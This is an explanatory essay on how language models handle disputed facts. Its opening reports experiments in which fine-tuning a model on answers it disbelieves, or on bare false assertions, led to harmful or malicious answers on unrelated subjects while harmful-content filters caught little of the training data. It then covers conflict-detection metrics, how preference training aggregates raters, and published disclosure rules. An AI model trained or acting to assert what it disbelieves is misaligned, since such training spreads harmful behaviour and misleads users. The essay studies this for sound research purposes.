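Some developers may be tempted to create such gaps on purpose, for example by training a model to repeat an official position that its other training contradicts. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this training can damage a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In trivia, a mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful in itself. They then asked open questions on other subjects and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that showed harmful or malicious tendencies.

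The model gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and more than 60 per cent of the time after training on the worst, though its general abilities were nearly intact. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model disbelieved the training answers more strongly. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

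The least believable answers are also the most absurd, so disbelief may not be the cause. A model trained on them could instead learn to imitate someone who doesn't care about being right, much as the persona hypothesis would predict. A second experiment separates these explanations better. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose outcomes the model already firmly believed, and trained it on a false outcome for each, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false outcome was true.

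Both versions of the training data, a coherent story and bare assertions, taught the model to state the same falsehood, but the story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. It also made the model believe the falsehood more. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those that still believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2 per cent of either version.

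The evidence covers only a few facts, one fine-tuning method, and the Qwen and Gemma model families. The two versions also differed in wording. If the result holds more widely, a developer who wants a model to convey a position it disbelieves should first try attributing the position to whoever holds it. "The ministry's position is that the treatment works" can be true whatever the model believes about the treatment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test whether training on such sentences avoids the problem.

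### Measuring unacknowledged conflict

When the conflicting sources are in the prompt, a reader can check whether the answer mentions the conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. A language model splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

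A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so a qualified claim can pass. For example, "everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a document about allergies, but "most people should get vaccinated, except those with certain allergies" doesn't.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 controversial topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. Between 50 and 56 per cent of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and to point out disagreements hardly changed the share. The most detailed instructions lowered it from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

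These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a report states that A found one thing and B found the opposite, the program may split the sentence into two claims and count both as conflicted, although the report has acknowledged the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why detailed instructions to attribute claims didn't lower the score. The measure therefore favours qualified assertions over attribution. It counted half the claims as conflicted, but fewer than half may have been misleading.

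The evidence is stronger for using conflict as a warning signal. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues had models answer from search results, checked the answers for conflicts and asked the models to reconsider. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent when a prompt only asked it to attend to the evidence. On questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 74 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 3 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

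One of the spoiled answers from the same experiments was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The correct option was that only importing and selling it are illegal, but the model switched to the wrong one because several documents agreed on it. The check counts documents without judging them, and models are poor at telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so a model that notices a conflict may still resolve it incorrectly.

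### When the raters disagree

Fine-tuning with human feedback also requires combining the judgments of the people who rate the answers. In the standard method, a reward model gives each answer a score u, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters want different things, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

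An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives. If the training data compare every pair equally often, the penalty on the reward model is lowest when, for every answer a,

Σ (share preferring a to b) = Σ 1/(1 + e^(u(b) − u(a)))

where both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the Borda count. The right side grows with u(a), so a higher Borda count means a higher score.

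Suppose raters compare three answers about the treatment: "It works", "It doesn't work" and a survey of the trials. Fifty-five per cent rank "It works" first, the survey second and "It doesn't work" last. The other 45 per cent rank the survey first, "It doesn't work" second and "It works" last.

| Answer | Preferred to "It works" | Preferred to the survey | Preferred to "It doesn't work" | Borda count |
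|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It works" | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Survey | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| "It doesn't work" | 0.45 | 0 | | 0.45 |

The survey gets the highest score, although a majority prefers "It works". If nobody had submitted "It doesn't work", "It works" would have beaten the survey by 55 to 45. So whether training favours a verdict or a survey can depend on a third answer that nobody ranks first.

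A single score also hides disagreement. Two answers get equal scores whether every rater is indifferent between them or half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would reveal a dispute.

Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that when the reward model is restricted to simple linear scores, the standard method can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues dropped the scores and trained a model to produce answers that raters prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. In the example, their method selects "It works" whether or not the third answer is present, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. The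 other 45 per cent of raters then have no influence on the result.

All these methods combine preferences. If raters prefer answers that match their own opinions, a better voting rule gives a fairer count of those opinions, but that count is not evidence about whether the treatment works.

### Published rules for disputed questions

Some organisations have published rules for reporting disputed claims, and Wikipedia's are the oldest discussed here. Its editors must represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count. Editors normally leave out the views of tiny minorities, so an article about the Earth needn't discuss the idea that it is flat. In effect this is a linear pool restricted to reliable sources and published as a survey instead of a single number. It shares the weakness of linear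 pools, since ten publications that repeat one study can make its conclusion look prominent.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Models should describe the significant views on a disputed question and give each one attention in proportion to the evidence for it. The Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If a confident answer means a probability of 1, a hedged answer 0.8 and no answer 0.5, the five scores are 0, 0.04, 0.25, 0.64 and 1.

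Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on the model's own judgment. Under it, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of official scientific or government bodies. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because of their values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state the answer plainly.

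A July 2025 executive order set two "unbiased AI" principles for language models that US federal agencies buy, and the White House budget office issued guidance on them that December. The first principle requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires them to be ideologically neutral, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

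All four sets of rules treat factual questions differently from questions of value, and none requires equal time for every view. They differ over who decides that a question is settled. Wikipedia relies on reliable sources, and Anthropic relies largely on the model's reading of the evidence. The executive order lets a purchaser help decide, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. People who disagree about what counts as fact and what counts as ideology will also disagree about whether a model complies.

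### A verdict or a survey

A model risks false certainty if it always gives a verdict and false balance if it always surveys the views. The Brier score, on which lower is better, allows a rough comparison of the two errors. Stating a probability q instead of the model's true degree of belief b adds (q − b)² to the expected score. If a model believes a claim to degree 0.97 and presents it as an even dispute, it adds 0.22. If it believes a claim to degree 0.6 and asserts it outright, it adds 0.16. A flat assertion is closer to the model's belief than an even dispute only when that belief is above 0.75, and stating the probability avoids both errors.

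The case for giving a verdict is that the model is usually better placed than the reader to weigh the evidence. Someone deciding whether to take a treatment has usually not read the trials, and can't tell from a list of opinions which ones share a source or come from the manufacturer. If a model has read the trials but only lists their results, it leaves the hardest step, weighing them, to someone with less information. Listing results without a verdict also makes it easy to cast doubt on a finding by publishing a contrary view and waiting for the model to include it.

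The case for a survey of the sources is that the model may weigh the evidence badly. It may be overconfident after fine-tuning, or may have counted ten copies of one press release as separate sources. A reader who sees the sources has some chance of noticing. A popular model's mistake can also spread further than a newspaper's, because the model can give the same wrong verdict to millions of people. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, worry about this kind of dependence on AI, and want people to be able to check and refute what such systems tell them. When a dispute is about values, such as whether animals should have legal rights, there may be no true answer for the model to give.

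Most objections to giving a verdict on a factual question apply only when the verdict comes without reasons. A model can estimate how likely the claim is, describe the main evidence on each side and explain which sources it discounted. Readers can then use the estimate alone or check the reasoning behind it. For questions of value, a survey of the main views is the better default, though the model should still give a verdict on any factual claims that the two sides rely on.
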